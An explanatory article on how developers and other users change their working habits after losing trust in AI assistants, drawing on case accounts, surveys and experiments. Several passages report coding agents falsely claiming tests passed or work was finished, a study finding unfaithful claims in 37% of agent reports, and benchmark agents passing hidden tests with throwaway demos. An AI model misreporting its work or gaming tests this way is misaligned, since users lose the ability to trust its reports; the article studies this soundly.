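# How users change their working habits after losing trust in AI assistants

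## What does it mean to lose trust in an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks. Losing trust in one means expecting worse work from it than before, often because it made a mistake or reported unfinished work as finished. Many people who lose trust keep using the assistant, but they check its work more, add instructions and safeguards, and do some of the work themselves.

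Most of what researchers know about these habits comes from software developers who work with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands in a software project over many steps. The programmer Simon Willison emphasizes that tools like Claude Code and Codex CLI can run the code they are working on to see whether it works. The developer describes a feature or a fault, and the agent works on it and then writes a short report of what it did. Few developers follow every step, so they often know only what is in the report.

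### One developer's case

In *Babysitting the Agent* (2026), Christopher Meiklejohn describes two weeks of building a social app for live-music fans, mostly with a coding agent. The agent once reported that the tests on his machine had passed, when the latest run was an old one from a different piece of work. Then it redesigned the app's festival pages. The automated tests showed 543 passes and no failures, the screenshots looked fine, and Meiklejohn accepted the change. But on the live site, the banner was a solid black rectangle, the cards on the index page did not respond to clicks, and half the page did not match the design. Fixing this took five more rounds of changes.

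AI agents had written nearly all of the tests too, which makes the 543 passes weaker evidence than they look. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), tests are no longer independent evidence once AI produces both the code and the tests, and users have to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. Meiklejohn, who writes about distributed computing and fault injection (breaking software on purpose to see how it copes), still has the agent write the code but now clicks through every finished feature himself.

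That clicking is a verification ritual, a check that a user habitually performs on an assistant's work whether or not it catches errors. Meiklejohn's checks do catch many errors.

He also wrote 52 new guardrails in 14 days. One is a script that blocks him and the agent from uploading code unless the tests have run since the latest change. This is a redundant constraint, an instruction or safeguard that would be unnecessary if the assistant reliably followed what it had already been told. Other redundant constraints go into a rules file, a text file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. By March 2026, his CLAUDE.md contained a rule in capitals about "evidence-based bug fixing", as he recounts in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (2026). He added it after the agent applied a fix for one faulty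 function to three working ones and broke them. Users can also add rules without having been disappointed. *give claude a feedback loop*, a guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, suggests this one to everybody: "Run the tests before reporting a task complete, and show the output."

The remaining habit is refusing to delegate a task, or a kind of task, to the assistant. In June 2026 Meiklejohn spent a night watching 49 of 168 automated test runs fail, largely because many separate agent sessions had built up shared test data that nobody had designed as a whole. He concluded in *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (2026) that "cross-session structure is the one thing I can't delegate". His refusal is partly a judgement about what an agent can see from inside one session, so lost trust may not be the only reason for it. He also upgraded his plan for the agent from $100 to $200 that same night.

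Three developers describe changing how they work after specific incidents, which is consistent with lost trust causing the change. Meiklejohn writes that each of the 52 guardrails was a response to a specific incident. In *The Stop Hook That Won't Let Claude Lie to You*, Eric Roby, writing as codingwithroby, describes asking an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reported that all tests now passed, but Roby ran them and found a failure. Roby calls this "the moment I stopped trusting agents to grade their own work" and recommends an automatic check that sends the agent back to work if it has not run the tests. In Adam Taylor's *I Spent 140 Sessions Using Claude Code*, the agent reported that seven database files had applied with "zero errors", but the record of commands showed that one file had never run and that the agent had not opened the error log. Taylor began comparing reports with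 records, tried a 2,000-word rules file, and then turned to scripts.

These are people's own accounts, and nobody measured their trust before and after. Stronger evidence about cause has to come from experiments in which researchers control when the assistant makes mistakes. We also can't infer a loss of trust from the habit alone. Willison also likes to see a feature working for himself before he releases it, and he presents this as ordinary good practice.

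### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers have used the word "trust" for an attitude, an intention and an action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) offers a widely used way to separate them, based on a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines such as autopilots. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output or letting the machine act, whatever the person's attitude.

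Lee and See use a chain of steps from social psychology to connect trust to action. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload or of the operator's confidence in their own skill.

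The chain can break the other way too. Taylor has stopped believing the agent's reports and still uses the agent every day.

Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the qualities of a system that justify relying on it. People can trust a system that lacks these qualities and distrust one that has them, for instance because its behaviour is opaque to them.

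People also trust some parts of a system more than others. Taylor rates the agent's code as excellent and its reports as unreliable. Lee and See call this functional specificity and consider it a strength, because trust that varies by function is more likely to match what each function can do. Much of the "lost trust" among developers may be limited to certain functions in this way.

Accepting an assistant's output does not prove trust in it. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. They measured trust by questionnaire and left out the acceptance rate, a common measure in earlier work, because accepting code is a behaviour. On average the students' trust rose, yet after a ten-day project they stressed that Copilot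 needs a competent programmer who can do some of the work by hand. A student who holds this view might accept a suggestion just to run it and see what is wrong with it.

The same difficulty arises with permission prompts, where an agent requests the user's approval before taking an action such as running a command or changing a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A researcher who counted only approvals would mistake these careful reviewers for trusting users.

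Skipping checks doesn't prove trust either, since someone in a hurry may skip a check without being confident in the result. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed informal writing about "vibe coding", or describing the software one wants to an AI and reviewing little of the code. Of 132 passages about quality checks, it classed 48 as skipped checks and put 24 in a separate category, uncritical trust, where people believed the code worked without checking it.

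### Correction or overreaction

Whether a loss of trust is a good thing depends on how reliable the assistant was. Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and capability. Calibrated trust fits how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand, overtrust exceeds that level, and distrust falls short of it.

For the behaviour that results, they use terms from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 reviewed how people work with automated systems. Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation. Misuse is overreliance, and Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. (Parasuraman and Riley have a further term, abuse,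 for designers and managers who automate work without regard to the people who must work with the result.)

"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal checks will produce about ten false alarms for each real one. Operators may well start to ignore it, even though it has never missed a fault.

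The table sets the assistant's reliability on a task against the user's reliance.

| | High reliance | Low reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable assistant** | Appropriate use: the user gets the benefit | Disuse: the user avoids or redoes work that the assistant does well |
| **Unreliable assistant** | Misuse: errors pass into the user's work | Justified caution: the user checks the work or keeps the task |

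A user who loses trust in an assistant and acts on it relies on the assistant less. This is a correction if the assistant is unreliable, but an overreaction, perhaps to a single bad experience, if it is reliable.

Placing a real person in the table is harder. Meiklejohn logged 22 notable failures in one week and 34 in the next, and in about half of them the agent had reported that something worked when it did not. But a log of failures leaves out the successes, so it cannot give the agent's error rate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents in general misreport their work. They compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. On that evidence, developers are right to stop taking completion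 reports at face value.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Suppose a report is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong report wastes *L* minutes if it slips through, and a check takes *c* minutes and always finds the problem. Checking saves time on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 0.37, a ten-minute check is worthwhile when a missed error would waste more than 27 minutes. If *p* is 0.01, the error would have to waste almost 17 hours. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 37% includes small slips, such as a miscounted list of files, and real checks miss things. Still, a sensible checking habit can become wasteful if the assistant improves and the user does not notice.

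The table is also a simplification, because reliance comes in degrees, as Lee and See acknowledge, and the same assistant can be reliable at writing a function but unreliable at reporting whether it works. Meiklejohn fits both columns because he delegates almost all of the typing but almost none of the final judgement.

### Following what the user asked for and meant

An assistant's reliability can be judged by how well it does what its user asks for and wants. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "aligned" in this limited sense, for an assistant that follows both the developer's instructions, meaning what they explicitly ask for, and the developer's intentions, meaning what they actually want. An agent breaks an instruction if it turns a minimal database change into a full migration, against the developer's stated limits. If a developer asks for pagination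 and wants numbered pages, an agent that builds endless scrolling has interpreted the request plausibly but missed the intention. The paper leaves out broader matters such as the user's values, because chat records cannot reliably show them.

Their evidence consists of session logs, each of which records a user's messages and the assistant's replies and actions during one piece of work. They searched the logs for pushback, meaning a user's correction, rejection or failure report in reply to the assistant's work.

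Developers of AI systems mostly measure quality with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Coding agents are almost always scored on whether their code passes a hidden set of tests, according to *Building to the Test* (2026). In its experiments, some agents passed the tests with a throwaway demonstration and left the requested software library unused or missing. Benchmark runs of this kind usually involve no real developer who could object that the result is not what they meant.

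### Why most of the evidence comes from developers

Coding agents have spread quickly. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using them, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Programming also leaves unusually good records, because developers store rules files and safeguards alongside their code, and some publish their session logs. Tang and colleagues used such logs to study 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Developers can also often test a claim about software easily by running the program, whereas a lawyer or a teacher who doubts an assistant's draft may have no equivalent test.

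The public logs come from developers who chose to share them. Tang and colleagues warn that this favours early adopters and under-represents private projects and work inside companies. The logs also contain no pushback to count when a developer loses trust and rewrites the code by hand without telling the agent.

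## How many developers distrust AI output?

Surveys can reach developers whose doubts don't show up in session logs. The best-known figures come from the yearly Developer Survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 33% trusted it. Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87% had "some level of trust". The question had changed between the two surveys, so the increase does not show that developers became more trusting.

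### Who takes part

Anyone can take the survey. Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it and the respondents may not represent developers worldwide, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). More than 65,000 people took part in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's owner, Prosus (2024), but the number fell to just over 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. These samples are still very large, which reduces random error, but their size won't correct the bias if people who are fed up with AI are more eager to fill in the survey or have stopped visiting the site.

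Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it licenses its archive of answers to AI developers. In its press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), its chief executive offered the site's "trusted human intelligence layer" as part of the remedy. This commercial interest is a good reason to read the full distribution of survey responses and not only the headlines.

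### Did trust collapse in 2025?

Stack Overflow's *Hype or not developers have something to say about AI* (2023) reported that 3% of respondents who used AI tools or planned to use them highly trusted their accuracy, and another 39% somewhat trusted it. That was the first year the survey covered AI tools. In 2024 and 2025, the survey asked, "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools as ..." The table compares the answers in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) with those from 2025. Stack Overflow published the shares for four of the 2025 answers, and the table lists the remainder as neutral.

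| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 26.6% | 21.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |
| People who answered | 37,302 | 33,244 |

Trust fell from 43% to 33% and distrust rose from 30% to 46%, but the two columns cover different groups of people. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents currently used AI tools, and almost exactly that many answered the trust question, so it seems that only users saw it. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about AI use, and 21.5% of them said they did not use AI tools. The trust question got 33,244 answers, so most of those non-users must have answered it too. Non-users probably trust AI tools less than users do, so including them would have lowered the overall trust figure even if no user had changed their mind.

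According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in the 2025 survey. Daily users made up 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so daily and weekly users who trusted AI were about 28.4% of all respondents. Overall, 32.7% of respondents trusted AI, so the remaining 4.3% were occasional users, non-users or both. The share of current users who trusted AI output was therefore between 36.2%, if that 4.3% were all non-users, and 41.7%, if they were all occasional users. This means trust among users fell by roughly 1 to 7 points, not 10, assuming that the figures for daily and weekly users count both "highly" and "somewhat" trust.

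The distrust figure is harder to adjust for non-users, because Stack Overflow did not publish it by frequency of use. If every non-user had distrusted AI output, distrust among users would have been 31%, almost the same as in 2024. Some non-users must have given a neutral answer, so distrust among users probably rose, but the published percentages are not enough to calculate by how much.

Favourable views of AI tools fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, but this comparison has a similar weakness. The number of answers in 2024 matches the number of people who used AI tools or planned to, while the 2025 total also includes people who neither used them nor planned to.

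Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) warns that a new neutral option "redistributed responses" in 2025, but the 2024 results already include a neutral answer, which more than a quarter of respondents chose. The change in who answered is a better reason for caution when comparing the two years.

### Where 29% and 31% come from

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives a different figure for trust in 2025: 29%, down from 40%. Both numbers match the "somewhat trust" row alone, with 29.6% truncated to 29%, so they exclude people who highly trusted AI output. The company's chief executive gave similar figures, about 40% and 30%, in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 29% and 33%, a few lines apart, as results of the same survey.

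Stack Overflow announced that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but no combination of the 2025 answers from all respondents adds up to 31%. The figure may come from the 2025 press release, in which "31% last year" was the share of developers who *distrusted* AI in 2024. If so, the announced rise compares trust in 2026 with distrust in 2024. The figure could also come from developers with more than ten years' experience, 31.1% of whom trusted AI output in 2025. In that case, the announced rise compares only those developers in 2025 with all respondents in 2026.

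In the press release, Stack Overflow also reports that three quarters of users said they don't trust AI answers, a much higher figure. This shortens what they were asked, which was to imagine a future in which AI could do most coding and pick the situations in which they would still want another person's help. Three quarters picked "When I don't trust AI's answers". Someone who trusts nearly every answer could still have picked that option, with the rare exception in mind.

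### The 2026 answers

In 2026 the question became "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", again "as part of your workflow". It no longer included the word "accuracy". Instead of answering on a scale from high trust to high distrust, respondents chose the statement that best described when they trusted the output. Of the 30,903 people who took the survey, 14,304 answered this question.

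| Answer in 2026 | Share | Total "trust" if this row and those above count |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% | 39.2% |
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% | 87.2% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% | |
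| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% | |

The share of developers who "trust" AI ranges from 6.6% to 87%, depending on which survey answers count as trust. Stack Overflow published the 87% figure, while *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), from the programmer-training company Ardan Labs, gives the 6.6% figure near the top.

Most of the range depends on how to count the 48.0% who trust output that they can easily verify. Lee and See define trust as an expectation about an uncertain outcome. A developer who accepts code after running it and seeing it work has removed much of the uncertainty, and may be trusting the check more than the assistant. But a developer who expects the code to be right and takes a quick look anyway could give the same answer, and the survey does not distinguish between the two. Respondents could also choose only one statement,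 although the answers overlap because someone might trust AI only for low-risk tasks and only when the result is easy to check.

The answer options changed between 2025 and 2026, so the change in results cannot show that trust recovered. A developer who expects frequent mistakes and always runs the tests might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026, with no change in attitude or habits. Four of the five substantive answers in 2026 begin with "I trust it", and none is neutral. The group of respondents also changed again. According to Ardan Labs, 83% of the 2026 respondents used at least one AI tool and 17% did not, but only 0.5% of those who answered the trust question chose the statement for people who were unsure or did not use AI. Most non-users, whose answers had probably lowered the 2025 figure, therefore seem to be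 missing from the 2026 answers to that question.

Question wording could produce an equally dramatic number in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, where 87% of respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents. A developer can be concerned about accuracy and still trust output that is easy to verify, so the 87% who were concerned in 2025 and the 87% who had some trust in 2026 could largely be the same kind of people.

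Trust may still have risen in 2026. Favourable views of AI tools rose from 60% to 62%, which would fit a small improvement in trust, but the loss of non-users could also explain the increase. Stack Overflow could have measured the effect of the new wording by giving the old question to a random half of its respondents.

### Experience and frequency of use

Trust in AI output varied only slightly with experience in 2025. Of developers with one to five years of work experience, 34% trusted it and 43% distrusted it. Among those with more than ten years, 31% trusted it and 47% distrusted it. People still learning to code were the most likely to trust it, at 37%, but 44% of them distrusted it.

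Trust varied far more with frequency of use, as 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. In a February 2026 survey designed with OpenAI, Stack Overflow asked almost 900 people what kept them from using AI to learn. Lack of trust in the results was a barrier for 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users.

None of this shows that using AI builds trust. Daily use may teach people where an assistant works well, but people who already trust an assistant are also likely to use it more, and those disappointed by its output may drop from daily to weekly use. An employer who requires AI tools would obscure the pattern further, because some developers would use the tools daily despite doubting them.

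Differences between countries were even larger. In the 2025 press release, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. The overall percentage therefore depends partly on how many people answer from each country.

### Other surveys

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 professional developers surveyed in October 2025. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so doubts about AI code help its business. Exceeds AI's *AI Developer Sentiment 2026* (2026), a blog post from another software vendor, cites the survey's finding that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct. The figure depends heavily on the word "fully", since few careful programmers would say they fully trust anyone's code. A developer who trusts AI output "when I can easily verify" it could belong to both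 Sonar's 96% and Stack Overflow's 87%.

The team behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchain applications, is less likely to be suspected of running its survey to sell a solution. Of the survey's 1,095 respondents in 2025, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output. That is close to Stack Overflow's 46% for the same year, though Solidity developers are a specialised group.

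Devographics surveyed developers about their overall opinion of AI between July and September 2026. The counts in *State of Devs 2026* (2026) show that 50% of the 4,866 people who answered were positive and 39% negative, although its written summary gives 49% and 42%. Stack Overflow's respondents were much less negative that year, with 62% favourable to AI tools at work and 22% unfavourable. Neither question measures trust, because someone may dislike AI for threatening their job and still expect its code to work.

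DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that distrust of AI fell in 2025, while Stack Overflow reported record distrust. In Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 24% of respondents trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", and 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all". The low-trust group had been 39.2% in 2024, according to TechTarget (2025). TechTarget also reported that the share who trusted AI fell from 87.9% to 70%. But the 87.9% and the 39.2% for 2024 add up to 127%, so people who trusted AI "a little" must have been counted in both groups. If they are counted the same way in both years, trust rose.

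### What yearly samples leave open

A survey that recruits new volunteers each year can't show whether any individual lost trust, even if its wording stays the same. In 2025, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI. At those rates, a survey that reached equal numbers of each would find 39.5% trust. If the next year's survey reached three daily users for every weekly user, it would find 44%, even if nobody had changed their mind. The total can also stay steady while thousands of people lose trust and thousands of others gain it, and those who lose it may stop taking the survey.

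Researchers can avoid this by questioning the same people repeatedly, as Shah and colleagues did with their students. A quicker method is to ask people about their own past. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a survey of 163 software professionals in Finland, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. The answers depend on memory, which can be unreliable, but the researchers did at least ask each person directly, "has your trust in them changed in any way?"

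## What makes users lose trust, and does it come back?

When people explain why they trust an assistant less, they mostly describe mistakes. After the ten-day Copilot project, 26 of the 71 students in Shah and colleagues' study said their trust had fallen. Of those 26, 54% mentioned incorrect code, 31% said Copilot could not find the right place in the existing program to make a change, and 12% said it could not debug its own code.

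Most developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey were frustrated by AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite", as Vella and Blincoe note in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026). A user loses a few seconds to code that crashes immediately, but has to read almost-right code closely to find the fault, and may already have built on it. Vella and Blincoe questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. One recalled being "overconfident in the output" when an assistant got some templates completely wrong. Another kept getting outdated methods even after telling the assistant which version they were using, and went back to the documentation.

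A false claim of completion also makes the user doubt the assistant's later reports, as Eric Roby and Adam Taylor did after catching one.

Users also object when a company changes a product without telling them, as some Claude Code users did in 2026. What they learned about the old version may no longer apply, and they don't know when to start checking again.

### What forum posts can show

Developers also complain about AI assistants on public forums, without a researcher asking them to. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,253 comments about GitHub Copilot from Stack Overflow, Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The team searched these for 266 security terms and found about 3,360 candidates. One researcher read every candidate from Stack Overflow and Hacker News and kept those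 that voiced a concern about security, privacy or trust. Reddit had too many to read, so the team searched its candidates again for the six words that had worked best on the other two sites, including "leak", "insecure" and "trust", and read only the matches. This left 383 comments, written between June 2021 and March 2025.

Software then sorted the comments into 11 clusters of similar meaning. One researcher read the small clusters in full and samples of the large ones, and merged the clusters into four themes: leaks and manipulation of training data, insecure code, licensing, and loss of trust together with overdependence. Some of the mistrust came from experience. One Reddit user described a workplace that had banned Copilot because the people using it were "seemingly forever fixing bugs". In the same theme, other commenters worried that beginners would trust Copilot blindly.

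Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used ChatGPT as a second reader for two of the three sites. They report almost perfect agreement between its labels and the researcher's, with Cohen's kappas of 0.91 and 0.94 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But the researcher reconsidered the labels wherever the two disagreed, and the agreement seems to have been measured afterward. Having two people label independently would be a stronger test of the labels' reliability.

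The 383 comments are 2.7% of the original collection, but that figure is not an estimate of how many Copilot users have lost trust. The researchers kept only comments that voiced a concern, which excluded satisfied users. People may also be more likely to post when something has gone wrong. Suppose 1% of users have a problem and one in five of them posts about it, while one in 500 of the rest posts anything. About half the posts would then be complaints, even though 99% of users had no problem.

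The question that starts a discussion can add to the imbalance. One Reddit thread sampled for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is titled "Devs using AI coding agents: where does trust break in your workflow?" Even a developer who is happy with an agent would answer it by describing a failure.

A count of posts about "lost trust" could easily mix distrust of an assistant with distrust of the people using it. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), another study of developers' discussions, includes a label in its coding scheme for lost trust in contributors and in collaboration because of AI content. One engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study likewise trusted colleagues who rely heavily on AI "much less" to know what their code does.

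### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Forum posts can't prove that a mistake caused a loss of trust, because nobody controlled who saw the mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, that did control this, though they used statistical forecasting models rather than AI assistants.

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school's admissions officer. They had to predict how well past students had done relative to their classmates, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, to make 15 predictions of their own and see the results, to do both, or to do neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's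 predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen its predictions were much less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in the model was 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

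The pattern held in a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. It also held when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. But the effect was not always large. In the biggest experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

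This is causal evidence that seeing errors reduces reliance. Participants who chose their own predictions over the model's were refusing to delegate, in a simple form. But they had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, while a developer can check an agent's work and keep the good parts.

Most participants in the experiments who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it, so the results don't show a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point to how widely people already rely on algorithmic advice. The two findings are compatible if people start out favouring algorithms and change their minds after seeing mistakes.

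### How long the damage lasts

Dietvorst and colleagues measured one choice after a run of feedback, so their experiments can't show whether trust recovers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) followed people through a betting game with a simulated AI. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were right. The questions had invented premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

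Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and was more confident when it was right. For one group, though, it answered questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with 70% to 100% confidence. It then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

The confident errors lowered bets by about 1.4 cents. Participants who saw them bet 5.4 cents on average up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after that, while participants who saw none bet 6.6 and then 6.8 cents. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect, and nine errors did not lower bets more than five did. Correct answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, but by less.

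People's ability to judge the AI's answers recovered more than their willingness to bet on them. After the AI made nine confident errors, people judged 72% of its answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after that, compared with 92% for people who saw no such errors. Their continued reluctance to bet cost them money. Gains and losses were equal, so players would have won the most on average by betting the full ten cents whenever they were more than 50% sure.

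The bets measure trust imperfectly because participants bet on their own judgement of the answer. Someone certain that the AI was wrong could also bet ten cents. Part of the drop may therefore come from participants losing confidence in their ability to judge the AI's answers.

When only the maths answers or only the trivia answers included confident errors, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. So trust can vary by function, as Lee and See described, but a failure in one function can still reduce trust in another.

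Since the AI was simulated, the result doesn't depend on how good language models were in 2023. The experiment's main weakness is its short timescale. The game took under seven minutes on average, so "slow recovery" means that bets stayed low for the next 45 questions. To find out whether a developer needs days or months to regain trust, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a current coding agent over weeks of real work.

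### Trust that rises and then falls

Shah and colleagues measured students' trust over a longer period, before and after a lecture on Copilot and again after the project. They also asked students directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, which included a short exercise, 49.3% reported more trust and 16.9% less. After the project, 39.4% reported more and 36.6% less. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen after the lecture, 14 said it fell during the project.

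Average scores on the trust questionnaire still rose slightly. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15 on a five-point scale, but neither change was statistically significant. After the project, only one of the six items rose significantly, the statement that Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's. Many students' trust therefore moved in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show.

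Users' trust changed because of what they saw Copilot do. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code. Of those whose trust stayed the same, 29% said Copilot had performed as they expected, as one would hope if their trust was calibrated.

The project was much harder than the lecture exercise, so students could run into new kinds of failure even if Copilot hadn't got any worse. The instructor's introduction may also have raised their trust at the start. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the later drop in trust came from longer use, the harder task or the introduction.

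Some working engineers also became less cautious, while others became more so. Ninety-five of Vella and Blincoe's participants answered both questionnaires. In the second, one person remembered using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure. Vella and Blincoe did not measure trust before and after, so although the extra checking occurred alongside doubts, lost trust may not have caused it.

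### Overreaction or correction?

A fall in trust after a mistake may be an overreaction to a visible error or a correction of initial overtrust.

Some users start out expecting too much. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of vibe coding, cites earlier research in which some users of coding assistants wrongly assumed that the model could open web addresses or remember previous sessions. Such users will be disappointed even if the assistant works as intended.

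The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues are a rare chance to compare the two explanations, because the researchers knew how good the model was and asked participants how good they thought it was. The table gives participants' average beliefs, with the first two rows from the largest airline experiment and the last from the first admissions experiment. The 18% is calculated from the model's average bonus of $1.78 out of $10.

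| Belief about the model | Saw no predictions | Saw the model's | Saw the model's and their own | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States ranked exactly right, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Students placed within five percentiles | 47% | 28% | 37% | about 18% |

People who had not seen the model make predictions expected it to be exactly right five times as often as it was. Watching it halved that expectation but did not fully correct overtrust on this measure. But people who had not watched the model slightly overestimated its average error, and those who saw both sets of predictions overestimated it even more.

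Their choices look more like an overreaction. People who saw both sets of forecasts in the airline experiment put the model's average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. On average, they thought the model was better, yet watching it made them less likely to choose it. A person's beliefs can become more accurate while their decisions get worse, so researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately.

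The slow recovery in the betting game is also partly reasonable. A participant who judged the AI by its share of correct answers so far would put its accuracy at about 47% after ten normal questions and five errors. After another 45 normal questions, that estimate would reach only 64%, still below the AI's normal 70%. But the estimate would rise throughout those 45 questions, and the bets didn't, so this reasoning explains only part of the slow recovery.

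A study of coding agents could test whether developers who lose trust after a failure are correcting earlier overtrust or overreacting. Before each task, developers would estimate how likely the agent is to succeed, and someone else would check the result. If a failure only corrects overtrust, these estimates should fall towards the agent's true success rate but not below it, and developers who knew that rate from the start should barely react. If people overreact, the estimates should fall below the true rate, even among developers who already knew it. The study could also tell half the participants that a human colleague made the same mistakes, to see whether people forgive a person more easily.

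### Repairing trust

The clearest success at getting people to use an imperfect algorithm came from giving them some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told participants that a model's predictions of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own, 32% chose the model. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions. People with these options also made more accurate predictions overall, because they relied on the model more.

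A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control was necessary. When people could not adjust the model's predictions, 47% chose the model. The share was 68% when they could change predictions by up to two percentiles, and 71% when the limit was five or ten. Those with the two-percentile limit changed predictions by 1.3 percentiles on average. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, but not necessarily a lot.

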